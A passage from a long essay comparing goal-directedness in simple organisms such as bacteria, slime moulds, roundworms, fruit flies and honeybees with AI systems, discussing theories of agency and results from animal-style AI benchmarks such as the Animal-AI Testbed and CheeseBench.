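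The comparison is also a problem for Lee's argument. If a brain has goals of its own even though natural selection shaped it to serve genes, we can't conclude that an AI system has none just because people shaped it to serve them. Lee has to rely on self-replication to distinguish the two cases. But self-replication explains how an organism came to have goals, and an individual can have goals without being able to reproduce. A mule normally can't reproduce, yet it looks for food much as a horse does.

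Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, base their case on self-maintenance instead. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. An agent has a goal only if it wants something, and it can want something only if it has needs.
2. An organism has needs because it has to keep making and repairing itself. Its parts exist by means of the whole and for the sake of the whole.
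3. It also regulates its own boundary, so what it does next depends partly on its internal organisation and not only on its surroundings. Roli and colleagues call this a choice. They attribute it to all living things, including bacteria, and don't take it to imply consciousness.
4. An AI system doesn't make or maintain itself. Its inputs determine its outputs, and its designers supply the function that scores its performance.
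5. Nothing therefore matters to an AI system, and it has no goals.

Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, restates the central claim: living systems can set their own goals because they manufacture themselves.

Roli and colleagues then argue that this limits what AI can do. They use the psychologist James Gibson's term "affordance" for anything around an agent that helps or hinders it in reaching its goals, such as a climbable step or a locked door. Nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance. An engine block can serve as a tractor chassis, a paperweight or a tool for cracking coconuts, and we can't deduce the last use from the others.

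Roli and colleagues hold that a program can only make deductions from the categories it already has. It can work out that the block will crack a coconut if it has the facts that the block has hard, sharp corners and that coconuts break on them. A robot without those facts might bump into the block and register a sharp corner, but it couldn't tell that this was progress and pushing the block left was not, so it could succeed only by luck. They apply the same reasoning to deep learning because, although nobody writes the categories down, the training data and the scoring function still limit what the system can find.

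This second part of the argument is weaker than the first. Even if nobody can list all the uses of an engine block, a program might still find a new one. A person who cracks a coconut on the block already knows something about shells and hard edges, and Roli and colleagues don't show that a program with the same knowledge couldn't do the same. Their examples of improvisation are Caledonian crows and chimpanzees. They offer no observation of a bacterium finding a new use for anything, but infer that simple organisms must have a limited form of the ability because evolution needed it to produce more complex behaviour. In The Next Web's account of Lee, by contrast, genes fully control the behaviour of single-celled organisms.

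Their claim that an AI system's inputs determine its outputs is also open to challenge. A reply in *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, points out that a language model has an internal history in its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and a short-term one in the text it is processing. This seems right about memory, but a language model still doesn't build or repair itself.

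Roli and colleagues conclude that AI can't reach general intelligence by its current methods, because general intelligence includes choosing one's own goals. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks argue in a *Nature* commentary that some AI systems already have general intelligence by reasonable standards. Even if they're right, that wouldn't show that these systems have final goals of their own, since a system might be able to solve almost any problem we give it without ever pursuing one of its own.

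It isn't clear that a worm does any better by that standard. The worm didn't choose its hunger, which came from natural selection. It can learn new ways to find food, just as an AI agent can form new subgoals to book a holiday. If having final goals of one's own means having chosen them, there is little evidence that either the worm or the AI agent qualifies. If it only means that the goals serve the agent's own survival, the worm easily qualifies, but then the argument no longer depends on the ability to form new goals.

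### Goals as a way of describing behaviour

Other writers don't think having a goal is a fact about what happens inside an agent. In 2016 Sutton took up a definition by John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, who called intelligence "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". Sutton asked how we can tell whether something has a goal, and borrowed his answer from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. According to Matuschak's summary in *Rich Sutton*, a goal-seeking system is one we can understand more usefully by its outcomes than by its mechanisms.

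For Dennett and Sutton, having a goal is a relation between a system and an observer. A person who lives in a house with a thermostat does best to think of it as trying to keep the rooms at 20 degrees, but a technician repairing the same thermostat has to think about its switches and wires. *John McCarthy's definition of intelligence*, mkschleg's notes on Sutton's 2020 version of this idea, describes the appearance of having goals as a mirage that vanishes for the person doing the repairs.

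The first section defines a goal by what behaviour reliably achieves. That definition also covers thermostats, worms and AI agents, but we can test whether it applies by changing the conditions, and the result doesn't depend on who is observing. Under Sutton's definition, the answer does depend on the observer, which makes comparisons with simple organisms odd. If researchers worked out exactly how a worm's neurons produce its movements, they would have less use for the idea that it has goals, yet they might go on attributing goals to a language model simply because it has too many weights for anyone to follow. A defender of Sutton could reply that "it's looking for food" would remain the quickest way to predict where the worm will end up, however well we understood its neurons.

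Roli and colleagues discuss a related objection that it may be impossible to tell a true agent from a sophisticated imitation. They mention a dot of red light at the Exploratorium, a science museum in San Francisco, that slips away whenever a visitor tries to touch it. Simple feedback controls the dot, but its movements can seem intentional. They deny making the same mistake about organisms. Their theory also explains how organisms maintain and repair themselves, while a theory of inputs and outputs doesn't. They admit, however, that nobody has yet tested these basic abilities in a laboratory.

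Which view is more useful depends on what we want to know. To predict whether an AI agent will find a way round a website that refuses its request, we only need to know which outcomes its behaviour reliably brings about. But describing its behaviour probably isn't enough to establish whether anything can be good or bad for the agent itself.

### Two animats with the same behaviour

In *A Tale of Two Animats*, Albantakis (2017) tried to separate these questions in a world simple enough to inspect completely. Her animats, simulated animals like Wilson's, lived on a 16-by-36 grid in which blocks fell one at a time, drifting left or right. An animat could move one square left or right at each step. It had to catch blocks of size 1 and avoid blocks of size 3.

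Each animat had a brain of at most two sensors, two motors and four hidden elements, each either on or off. The brains started with no connections. In each generation, the simulation selected animats by how many blocks they had correctly caught or avoided, and added random mutations. Albantakis evolved 50 separate populations for 60,000 generations, and 13 of those populations produced animats that never made a mistake.

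These animats differed in their strategies and wiring. In seven of the 13 populations, signals passed only forwards, from sensors to motors, while in the other six some elements also fed signals back. Albantakis compared one brain of each kind. Both caught every small block and avoided every large one, so by a behavioural definition both had the goal of doing so.

Albantakis used integrated information theory, a contested theory of consciousness, to reach a different conclusion. The theory assigns a system a number, Φ (phi), that roughly measures how much information the system would lose if we cut it into parts. Φ is above zero only if every part affects the rest and the rest affects it. In one brain, the two hidden elements fed back to each other and formed a small unit with a Φ above zero, while the forward-only brain had a Φ of zero. Albantakis therefore counts the first as containing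 an entity with some independence from its surroundings, and the second as a cascade of switches. She thinks that a system must be such an entity before a goal can mean anything to the system itself, and that even her integrated animats are far from having goals in that sense.

The experiment shows that animats with very different wiring can perform equally well. Whether the difference in wiring matters for goals depends on which theory one accepts, and someone who rejects integrated information theory has no reason to attribute goals to one animat more readily than to the other.

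Feedback seemed to help with harder tasks. When the animats had to catch blocks of sizes 3 and 6 and avoid sizes 4 and 5, which takes more memory, they evolved more integrated brains. Albantakis suggests that integrated brains need fewer elements and connections in complex environments, but adds that a system without feedback could in principle do any task if it had enough elements and time. So an AI system with plenty of hardware could succeed in a complex environment without the integrated organisation that evolution tends to favour in small brains.

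### Agency on a map of cognition

*Cognition spaces* (Solé, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) maps organisms and machines in the same space, which has three axes: agency, computational complexity, and how strongly agents interact with each other. Living things are spread widely along the agency axis, from minimal organisms to humans, with honeybee colonies somewhere in the middle. Artificial systems cluster at high computational complexity and low agency, with a large gap between them and high-agency organisms.

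By agency, Solé and colleagues mean a system's capacity to regulate its interactions with its environment so that it continues to exist as an organised whole. This is the fourth question from the start of this section. They also give a formula. V is the system's viability, which measures how far it is from breaking down for good, for example by running out of energy. J(π) is the total viability that the system can expect over a period if it follows the policy π, its rule for choosing actions. Agency is how much J changes when the policy changes:

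𝒜 = |∂J/∂π|

Comparing just two policies gives a rough illustration. Suppose a bacterium can expect a total viability of 80 if it swims towards food and 30 if it swims at random, so its choice of policy makes a difference of 50. A chess program stays on its server whether it plays well or badly, so the difference is 0. Solé and colleagues observe that people can copy, pause or reset an artificial system without any loss to it, and that failure usually has few lasting consequences for the system.

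Solé and colleagues placed systems on the map without calculating 𝒜 for them. They call the spaces non-metric, which means that distances have no numerical meaning. Distances on the map can't show, for instance, that a honeybee has three times the agency of a robot. The gap between organisms and machines also follows partly from the definition of agency. If agency means keeping oneself in existence, a language model can improve at every task people give it without gaining agency.

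High agency in this sense doesn't require complex goals either. A boiler's safety valve opens when the pressure gets too high. If it stayed shut, the boiler would explode and destroy the valve, so the valve's survival depends heavily on its behaviour. A worm on a dish covered with food would score lower than the same worm in poor soil, because on the dish it could survive by doing almost anything.

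Solé and colleagues single out Walter's tortoises and the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby's homeostat as early examples of agency in machines. Whenever the homeostat left its viable range, it rearranged its own connections at random until it became stable again. It kept itself in balance, but Ashby could presumably have switched it off and on again without harming it, just as people can with a language model.

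Bruiger (2021), in *What is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?*, argues that things matter to organisms because their existence depends precariously on their surroundings, and that giving an AI system a body doesn't by itself create this dependence. A robot might learn to repair itself, but its parts probably wouldn't repair themselves as an organism's cells do.

It may be easier to make an AI system's future depend on its success than to make the system repair itself. A company that withdraws a language model because customers dislike its answers has made the model's future depend on its behavior. But the company can keep a copy of the weights and run the model again later, whereas a worm that starves to death can't be revived.

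## Observation of organisms: what bacteria, worms and insects do

Biologists can check whether a worm's goals are simple by watching worms. Even a bacterium has to find food while avoiding things that would harm it, and an insect has to balance many more needs.

### A bacterium with a four-second memory

*E. coli* lives in the guts of warm-blooded animals and survives for a while in water and soil. It senses its surroundings with five kinds of receptor protein that together respond to sugars, amino acids, acidity, temperature and oxygen. It moves in response to chemicals, a behavior biologists call chemotaxis.

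In 1972 Howard Berg and Douglas Brown published the tracks of 35 swimming bacteria, recorded with a microscope that followed one cell at a time. On average a cell swam almost straight for 0.86 seconds, at about 14 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) per second. It then tumbled on the spot for 0.14 seconds and swam off again at about 68 degrees to its old direction.

The bacterium can't steer towards food. It gets there by putting off the next tumble while conditions are improving:

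1. Food molecules bind to the receptors, which makes an enzyme attached to the receptors less active.
2. That enzyme switches on a messenger protein that causes tumbles. More food therefore means fewer tumbles and longer runs.
3. Over the next few seconds, other enzymes add small chemical tags to the receptors. The tags cancel the effect of the food, and tumbling returns to its usual rate.
4. The binding reflects how much food there is now, while the tags reflect how much there was a few seconds ago. The cell tumbles less only when the first exceeds the second.

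Experiments in the 1980s showed that the cell in effect compares the last second with the three seconds before it. A much longer memory would help little, because collisions with water molecules turn the cell well off course within about ten seconds.

A small bias in run length is enough to move the cell up the gradient. Suppose runs up the gradient last 1.2 seconds, runs down it last 0.9 seconds, and the two alternate. At 14 micrometres per second, the cell gains 4.2 micrometres with each pair of runs. Each pair takes about 2.4 seconds, including the tumbles, so the cell climbs a millimetre in under ten minutes.

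Reaching higher concentrations is a goal by the definition in the first section, since the bacterium manages it from any starting direction. It is less clear whether food itself is the goal, because Julius Adler showed in 1969 that *E. coli* also swims towards chemicals that resemble its food but that it can't digest.

### Slime mould and the experimenter's maze

Slime mould creeps over damp logs and leaf litter, eating bacteria and fungi and avoiding light. It also balances its diet. Audrey Dussutour and colleagues reported in 2010 that *Physarum* grows best on about twice as much protein as carbohydrate. When they offered it two foods that each had the wrong proportions, it spread over enough of each to bring its intake close to that ratio.

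The slime mould's best-known feat is solving a maze. In 2000 Toshiyuki Nakagaki and colleagues let one fill a maze three centimetres across and put food at two points. Within about eight hours it had withdrawn from the dead ends and kept a thick tube along the shortest route. It kept a stretch of 33 millimetres over one of 41, but showed no consistent preference between stretches of 44 and 45 millimetres.

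The slime mould's body is a network of tubes that pump fluid back and forth. A tube that carries a lot of fluid widens, and one that carries little shrinks. Suppose two equally wide tubes connect two food sources, and one tube is twice as long as the other. The short tube has half the resistance, so it carries 2/3 of the flow. If each tube's capacity then changes in proportion to its flow, the short tube has twice the capacity as well as half the length, so it carries 4/5. Its share rises to 8/9 and then 16/17 in the next two rounds, and continues to rise until the long tube has almost disappeared.

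Solé and colleagues describe the result as minimising the energy lost in transport:

½ Σ (L<sub>ij</sub> / D<sub>ij</sub>) × Q<sub>ij</sub>²

Here L<sub>ij</sub> is the length of the tube between points i and j, D<sub>ij</sub> is how easily fluid passes through it, and Q<sub>ij</sub> is the flow. The same mathematics describes current in a network of electrical resistors. Each tube responds only to its own flow, so no part of the slime mould has to calculate this sum or compare whole routes.

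Solé and colleagues also object to giving the mould all the credit. Without a maze, the mould spreads irregularly, following chemical traces of food. The walls reduce an open surface to a few corridors, so the experimenter has already solved part of the problem, though the walls don't indicate which route is shortest. Solé and colleagues call the maze and the mould together a case of "hybrid cognition".

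This objection has less force against a 2010 experiment in which Atsushi Tero and colleagues gave the slime mould no corridors to follow. They placed 36 pieces of food on an open surface, in the positions of cities around Tokyo, and the mould connected them with a network about as efficient as the region's railways. The researchers still chose where the food went, and they used light to keep the mould out of areas representing mountains and sea.

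### What a roundworm learns

In the wild, *C. elegans* thrives mainly in rotting fruit and plant stems, where bacteria are plentiful, although it is usually described as a soil worm. Its 302 neurons have about 7,000 connections, or some 23 per neuron, according to Khan and Venkatesan's *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence*. The worm uses these neurons to sense smells, tastes, touch, temperature and oxygen.

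Besides overheating and drying out, the worm risks eating deadly bacteria. In 2005 Yun Zhang, Hang Lu and Cornelia Bargmann tested worms with a strain of *Pseudomonas* that infects and kills them. Worms raised on harmless bacteria did not avoid the strain's smell at first, but after about four hours among the dangerous bacteria, they avoided it and went to the harmless bacteria instead. They still had the goal of eating but had changed which smell they treated as a sign of food, so the worm can learn a new subgoal.

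Worms may also have to cross a danger to reach food. In 2016 D. Dipon Ghosh and colleagues surrounded worms with a ring of concentrated sugar solution, which draws water out of a worm's body, and put a food smell outside the ring. Hungry worms were more likely to cross than well-fed ones. The researchers traced the difference to a neuron that makes the worm's danger sensors more sensitive. Hunger weakens that neuron's influence, so hungry worms avoid the barrier less.

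A programmer could get similar behaviour with a single threshold that falls as hunger rises, so the trade-off doesn't need a complex mechanism. But it does mean the worm's response to the ring depends on its internal state as well as on what it senses.

After the worm loses a patch of food, it turns often and stays nearby for about 15 minutes, then makes longer runs that take it elsewhere. This strategy is sensible when food comes in patches, and it requires a memory that lasts far longer than the bacterium's.

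### Navigation and choice in the fruit fly

Sarma and colleagues' figure of 100,000 neurons for the fruit fly is somewhat low. Researchers who mapped the whole brain of an adult female in 2024 counted 139,255. A fly has to find sugar, protein, water, a mate and, if it's female, somewhere to lay its eggs. It also has to escape predators, and it does much of this in flight.

In 2011, Tyler Ofstad, Charles Zuker and Michael Reiser tested flies' memory for places. They put walking flies on a floor of 64 tiles, all at an unpleasant 36 °C except for one at 25 °C. The cool tile looked like the rest, but patterns on the surrounding wall indicated where it was. Between trials, the researchers moved the cool tile and rotated the patterns with it, so the flies couldn't find it by returning to the same spot on the floor.

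Over ten trials, the flies took shorter and more direct routes to the cool tile. When the researchers removed the tile, the flies searched the place where the patterns indicated it should have been. They did not improve in the same way when the patterns did not reliably indicate where the tile was. So a fly can learn a location from its relation to distant landmarks, which is more than following a smell or a temperature gradient.

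The experiment gives limited support to Sarma and colleagues' claim that the fly navigates as well as the best autonomous vehicles of 2018. The fly only had to find one tile in a small arena, while a car in traffic has to find its way, obey rules and predict what other drivers will do.

Flies choose between needs as well as places. In 2021 Sherry Cheriyamkunnel and colleagues offered a choice between food and females to male flies that had gone without both. The males fed before courting, but their choice shifted with the quality of the food and how hungry they were, which a fixed ranking of needs would not produce.

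### Do honeybees add and subtract?

The honeybee results are the most surprising and the most disputed. Howard, Avarguès-Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Numerical cognition in honeybees enables addition and subtraction*, trained 14 bees to use colour as an arithmetic sign. Each bee flew into a Y-shaped maze and saw a card with one, two, four or five shapes. Blue shapes meant "add one" and yellow shapes meant "subtract one". The bee then flew into a second chamber and chose between two more cards. It got a drop of sugar water for a correct choice and a drop of bitter quinine for a wrong one.

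Training took 100 trials, which Garcia, Dyer and Howard, in *You can teach a honeybee maths in as little as 4 hours*, say lasted four to seven hours. Howard and colleagues then tested the bees on a card with three shapes, a number they had never seen as the starting card, and gave no rewards. Choosing at random would give 50%:

| Starting card | Right answer | Wrong answer | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|---|
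| 3 blue | 4 | 5 | 72.1% |
| 3 blue | 4 | 2 | 66.4% |
| 3 yellow | 2 | 1 | 63.6% |
| 3 yellow | 2 | 4 | 67.9% |

Memorising which numbers earned sugar with each colour can't explain these scores. In training, the right answers were 2, 3 and 5 after blue and 1, 3 and 4 after yellow. Every wrong answer in the tests had therefore earned the bees sugar with that colour in training, and neither right answer had. A bee relying only on that memory would have scored below 50%.

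The follow-up paper *Achieving arithmetic learning in honeybees and examining how individuals learn* (2019) explains how the design also excluded rules such as "choose the card most like the first one" and "after blue, choose the larger number". The team had expected each bee to improve suddenly once it grasped the rule, but found no consistent point at which this happened. The bees improved at different rates and in different ways.

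A bee could also pass all four tests without an exact idea of "one", by choosing slightly more after blue and slightly less after yellow. It might not even be judging number. If n equal squares have a total area A, their edges add up to 4√(nA). The researchers used 10 square centimetres of shapes on every card, so three squares would have 21.9 centimetres of edge, four would have 25.3 and five would have 28.3. A bee could pick the card with four by looking for a little more edge. However, Howard and colleagues varied the shapes and their sizes, and report that edge length did not consistently rise or fall with number.

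In *Non-numerical strategies used by bees to solve numerical cognition tasks* (2021), MaBouDi, Barron and colleagues examined cards from an earlier experiment by Howard's team on whether bees understand zero. The number of shapes on the cards and their edge length had a correlation of 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect match. MaBouDi and colleagues used the cards to train 10 bees to choose more shapes and 10 to choose fewer. When tested on new shapes, the bees followed the rule they had learned in 71.3% of choices.

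Two further tests separated number from the other cues. In one, every card had two shapes, but some cards had more edge, finer detail and shapes spread over a larger area. Bees that used only number should have had no preference, but 67.5% of choices matched the other cues. In the second test, the cards with two shapes had more edge and detail than the cards with three, and 63.3% of choices matched these cues rather than the number.

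MaBouDi and colleagues also built a model with nine neurons that learned the task from visual detail alone. It reproduced results that other researchers had taken as signs of counting, including those on zero. But this work covered only choosing more or fewer, and they did not repeat the arithmetic experiment.

Shaki and Fischer had earlier commented on three papers by Howard's team, calling the evidence for symbols and numbers in bees unclear, and the team published *Reply to comment on Howard et al. (2019)* in 2020. In 2026 members of the team addressed visual cues, using a mathematical model of bee eyesight to work out how much of each card a bee could see, according to ScienceAlert's *Bees Actually Can Count, New Study Suggests*. Bees see only coarse patterns, so much of the fine detail in the earlier analyses may be invisible to them. Once the researchers allowed for this, cards with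 more shapes no longer reliably had more visible detail. They concluded that bees were not "relying on spatial frequency alone" (the amount of fine detail), as quoted in Popular Science's *Honeybees understand basic math*.

This is a good reply to the claim that bees merely choose the busier picture, but it doesn't by itself explain why MaBouDi's bees preferred two shapes to three when the other cues favored two. Bees may be able to use number but prefer an easier cue when there is one.

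Counting might be easy for a bee. In *Insect-Inspired Sequential Inspection Strategy Enables an Artificial Network of Four Neurons to Estimate Numerosity*, Vasas and Chittka (2018) gave a simulated circuit of four neurons the visual input that a bee receives as it flies past the shapes on a card, and the circuit could estimate how many shapes there were. On this account, the task is easy largely because the bee's flight path brings the shapes into view one after another.

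Whether the bees judged number or edge length matters less for the comparison with AI than the flexibility of the rule they followed. In either case, they had to remember the first card, use its colour to decide between more and less, and apply the rule to a card they hadn't seen before, and they did this with fewer than a million neurons.

### How a bee chooses a flower

Bees constantly decide whether to land on a flower, but they probably never need to add one to a set of blue squares. In *How honey bees make fast and accurate decisions*, MaBouDi, Marshall and colleagues (2023) gave 20 bees 18 training trials with coloured discs. Discs of one colour always held sugar water, and discs of another always held quinine. Discs of three other colours held sugar water in 66%, 50% or 33% of trials and quinine in the rest.

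In the tests, which offered only plain water, the bees took an average of 0.6 seconds to land on a flower they were confident about, according to the University of Sheffield's *Honeybees make rapid, accurate decisions and could inspire future of AI*. Quick landings were more often correct than slow ones. MaBouDi and colleagues suggest this is because a bee needs strong evidence to land immediately but accepts weaker evidence the longer it hovers, since hovering uses time and energy.

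The bees rejected flowers more often than they accepted them, and many of the rejections were mistakes. This makes sense if one kind of error is worse than the other. A bee that passes a good flower loses one meal, but a bee that lands on the wrong one may meet a spider or a mantis.

When one colour was rewarded 66% of the time and the other 33%, the bees seemed to divide their landings roughly in proportion to the rewards. This can help among real flowers, which run out of nectar and refill, because a bee that never tries the worse colour can't find out that it has become the better one. If the chances never changed, a bee would do better to choose the better colour every time. It would then be rewarded on 67% of visits, against 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3, or about 56%, if it chose that colour two thirds of the time.

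The researchers then looked for the simplest model that behaved like the bees. A version that only gathered evidence for landing and for leaving did no better than chance. The one that worked also needed learned values for the colours and signals by which each option suppressed the other. This model is still small and resembles known pathways in the insect brain, but nobody has yet shown that bees decide this way.

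MaBouDi and colleagues claim that the bees' decision-making "rivalled that reported for primates". The university's press release goes further and describes the bees' decisions as more accurate than humans', but the experiment included no humans.

### What the laboratory leaves out

Bees in this experiment compared two colours and had no predators to watch for. MaBouDi and colleagues point out that in a meadow, a bee's decision to land may also depend on its past experience with that kind of flower, how much nectar and pollen it is carrying, and what its colony needs. The rewards also change. *Honey Bee Foraging Decisions Are Shaped by Floral Trait Distinctiveness* (Hernández, García and colleagues, 2025) found that bees' accuracy depended on how different the flowers looked and whether nectar was increasing or decreasing.

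Bee colonies have some abilities that tests of single animals, such as a Y-maze, can't reveal. When a colony has to move, scouts look for nest sites and indicate their locations with the waggle dance. They dance more intensely for better sites, which attracts more scouts to them. *How Approaches to Animal Swarm Intelligence Can Improve the Study of Collective Intelligence in Human Teams* describes how colonies consistently agree on the best site, even though most bees in the hive never visit any of the sites and most scouts visit only one. The colony makes this choice without any single bee comparing the sites.

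Laboratory experiments simplify the other organisms' environments just as much. A smooth gradient of one chemical is far simpler than the contents of a gut, and a worm on a dish usually has one kind of bacteria to eat and no predators. Researchers remove these complications because otherwise they couldn't tell which cue the organism was using.

Laboratory tasks can also bring out abilities that an animal rarely uses. Howard and colleagues accept that bees may do nothing directly equivalent to addition and subtraction in their normal lives, but suggest that the underlying skill, linking a flower's appearance to what it offers, is useful in foraging. The 72% therefore measures how well bees learn an unfamiliar task in an afternoon. A program that scored 100% on the same cards would have done better than the bees on that task, but it would not have had to find the maze, remember the way home,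 or stop for the day when the hive had enough sugar.

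## Controlled experiments: AI systems on tests built for animals

Animals can't be told the rules of a test, so they have to learn from experience what earns a reward. AI researchers have recreated many of these tests in simulated worlds. The Animal-AI Testbed contains 900 such tasks in a 3D arena, and its designers first used them in a competition in 2019.

*A Little Less Conversation, a Little More Action, Please* (Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues, 2024) describes the test environment. The agent is a ball in a square arena 40 times its width. Yellow and green balls act as food and give reward, and a green one also ends the task. Red balls and red patches of floor reduce the reward and end the task. The agent also loses reward steadily over time, so it scores higher if it gets the food quickly.

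The test has ten levels of 90 tasks each. In level 1 the agent only has to reach food. In level 2 it has to choose between foods worth different amounts, and in level 3 it has to get around walls and over ramps. Level 8 tests whether the agent acts as if food still exists after it disappears from view, and level 10 tests the agent's grasp of cause and effect, including tool use.

More than 60 entrants built agents for the 2019 competition. They didn't see the tasks beforehand, so they couldn't write a separate solution for each one. In a later study, 59 children aged 6 to 10 did 40 of the tasks, four from each level.

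In 2024 Mecattaf and colleagues gave the same 40 tasks to three language models that could process images: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The model received a picture of the arena and wrote a short script, for example to turn 90 degrees and go forward ten units. It got the next picture only after the script had finished. Each model tried every task three times.

The models passed some tasks in levels 1 and 2 and very few at higher levels. The children did better than the models at every level, and no model beat the ten best competition entries at any level. A worked example in the prompt made no clear difference on the first three levels.

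The controls probably explain part of the gap. A model that turned halfway round could sweep past food at 90 degrees without receiving a picture of it. Models also often narrowly missed the food and had to come back for it, with a limit of 30 scripts per task. The children could adjust their movements continuously and carry over what they learned from one arena to the next, while the models started each task afresh.

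These models are more than two years old, so we can't infer from the study how a model of late 2026 would do. The study also compares them with children, who are far more capable than a worm. The models came closest to succeeding on level 1, where the agent only has to reach food, and this is the level most like a worm's life.

### Nine rodent tasks drawn in text

*CheeseBench* (Bugaud, 2026) tested newer models on nine tasks from experiments on mice and rats. Each task is a grid of text characters, in which a hash sign is a wall and an arrow shows the model's position and direction. The model can step forward, turn left or right, or stay still.

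All nine tasks use the same prompt, which tells the model to maximise its reward and gives general advice, such as to repeat whatever earns reward. The prompt doesn't mention the goal of the task, so the model has to discover it, as in ARC-AGI-3, a later benchmark of unfamiliar games. A harness, the software that passes observations to a model and carries out its actions, shows the model its last five observations and actions. It also stores a note of up to 500 characters that the model writes to itself.

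The table lists the tasks and the success rate that Bugaud estimated for rodents.

| Task | What the animal has to do | Rodent reference |
|---|---|---|
| Morris water maze | find a platform hidden under the water | 85% |
| Barnes maze | find the escape hole among decoys | 80% |
| Star maze | take the right corridors to the goal | 80% |
| T-maze | choose the correct arm | 80% |
| Radial arm maze | empty four baited arms out of eight without revisiting any | 70% |
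| Delayed non-match to sample | after a pause, choose the option that wasn't there before | 80% |
| Operant chamber | press the lever that brings food | 90% |
| Shuttle box | cross to the other side when a signal warns of a shock | 70% |
| Place preference | spend more time in the chamber linked to reward | 75% |

The rodent figures average 78.9%. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 86.7%, GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored 82.2%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 81.1%. GPT-5.2 scored 75.6%, just below the rodent average. The best of the open-weight models, which anyone can download, scored 68.0%. An agent that acted at random scored 38.0%, so luck may account for much of even a fairly high score on some of these tasks.

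The models' scores differed most on the radial arm maze, where an agent has to remember which arms it has already visited, often for more than 20 steps. No open-weight model scored above 10%, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 100%. GPT-4.1, an older model from a leading company, scored 0%, and Bugaud reports that it mostly chose to stay where it was.

### Did the models really beat the rodents?

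No rodents have been tested in these grids. Bugaud estimated their scores from published learning curves, which record measures such as path length or number of errors, by choosing a standard for success and estimating how many trials would have met it by the end of training. Bugaud calls the results order-of-magnitude reference points. For instance, the 70% for the shuttle box comes from rats that had exercised on a treadmill. Rats that hadn't exercised reached about 53%, and using their figure would lower the rodent average to 77.0%.

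The text versions are also easier in some ways. In the Morris water maze, the mouse can't see the platform and has to learn where it is from landmarks around the pool. In Bugaud's version a symbol marks the platform, so a simple program that looks for the symbol and walks to it succeeds every time. The text version of the star maze also shows a goal that is hidden in the original. In this respect, the fruit flies that learned to find an unmarked cool tile passed a stricter test than the models did.

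Bugaud's scoring raised the models' results by counting only the best of three scores on each task. Each score came from a different view of the task: a map from above, a cropped map centred on the agent, or a rough first-person picture made of characters. Most of the leading companies' models had ten trials per view. With that many trials, a model whose true success rate was 50% in all three views would have a best score of about 63% on average. Bugaud reports that counting only the map from above lowers a model's score by roughly 5 to 15 points. Claude Opus 4.7 would then score between 72% and 82%, a range that includes the rodent average.

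Its lead is also small in absolute terms. Each of the nine tasks had ten counted trials, so 86.7% is 78 successes out of 90, and the rodent average corresponds to 71.

Small changes to the harness can matter more than that. Bugaud varied the settings for one open-weight model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and its score ranged from 20% to 57%. It did better with one past observation in its prompt than with ten, and worse when prompted to reason step by step. Even separate runs with apparently identical settings scored from 31.1% to 46.7%.

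Some of the differences favour the rodents. They were measured at the end of training, after 4 to 30 sessions depending on the task, whereas the models had a single run. But the models had probably read descriptions of these mazes during training, and were told in the prompt that they were in a behavioural experiment.

The best models of early 2026 can keep track of where they have been and work out the goal of most of these tasks without being told. This is a large improvement over the open-weight models in the same study. It is much less clear that the best models do any of this better than a mouse.

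### The test that a simple table passes

Most of the leading companies' models scored only 10% to 40% on the shuttle box, and the best of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored 60%. A much simpler program scored 100%. It used tabular Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning in which the program keeps a table with one entry for each combination of observation and action. The entry, Q, estimates how much reward will follow. After each action the program corrects the entry:

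Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s is the observation, a is the action, r is the reward, and s′ is what the program observes next. The maximum is over the actions a′ available at that point. As before, γ makes later rewards count for less. The number α sets how far one experience moves the entry.

Suppose every entry starts at 0, α is 0.5, and staying put during the warning signal brings a penalty of 1. If we ignore later rewards, the entry for staying falls to −0.5 after the first shock and −0.75 after the second. The entry for crossing is still 0, so the program favors crossing, and it needs no concept of a signal or a shock to do so.

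This program scored 0% on all the spatial mazes and averaged 31.2%, below the average for random action, so it isn't a better agent overall. It resembles the basic learner that Legg and Hutter compared with Deep Blue.

With only ten trials, four successes are compatible with a true success rate of about 17% to 69%. But counting the best of three views can only have raised the models' scores, so the failure is better established than the successes. Several models also showed the same weakness.

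Bugaud suggests that these models are cautious about acting while the rewards are still hard to interpret, so they lose time in trials of only 50 steps. Nobody has tested this explanation. The open-weight Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored 95%, so the problem doesn't affect all language models.

*C. elegans* can also learn to avoid things, such as the smell of harmful bacteria. The worm's nervous system is suited to learning about bacteria, whereas the model had to interpret a drawing made of characters, so this comparison doesn't show that Claude Opus 4.7 is worse than a worm at avoidance learning. But if Opus 4.7 was among the models that scored 40% or less here, it must have averaged at least 92.5% on the other eight tasks. A system can do very well on most of the animal tests it is given and still fail at something that much simpler learners can do.

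### Finding the way

The SPACE benchmark tests navigation more thoroughly than CheeseBench does, although on older models. *Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?* (Ramakrishnan, Wijmans and colleagues, 2024) presents the benchmark and concludes that spatial cognition has not yet emerged. In five of the 15 tasks, the model watches a video of a walk through an unfamiliar place, then has to answer questions about the layout or find its own way through.

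They score the last two tasks in the table below by the efficiency of the route:

S × L / max(P, L)

S is 1 if the model reaches the goal and 0 if it doesn't, L is the length of the shortest route, and P is the length of the route it took. A model that gets there by a route twice as long as necessary scores 50%. The figures are for first-person images, which are the closest to what an animal would see:

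| Task | GPT-4o | Random choice | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction to a landmark | 32.0% | 25% | 82.8% |
| Distances between landmarks | 36.5% | 25% | 83.2% |
| Picking the correct map | 33.3% | 25% | 96.6% |
| Retracing the route | 6.6% | 0% | not tested |
| Finding a shortcut | 6.4% | 0% | not tested |

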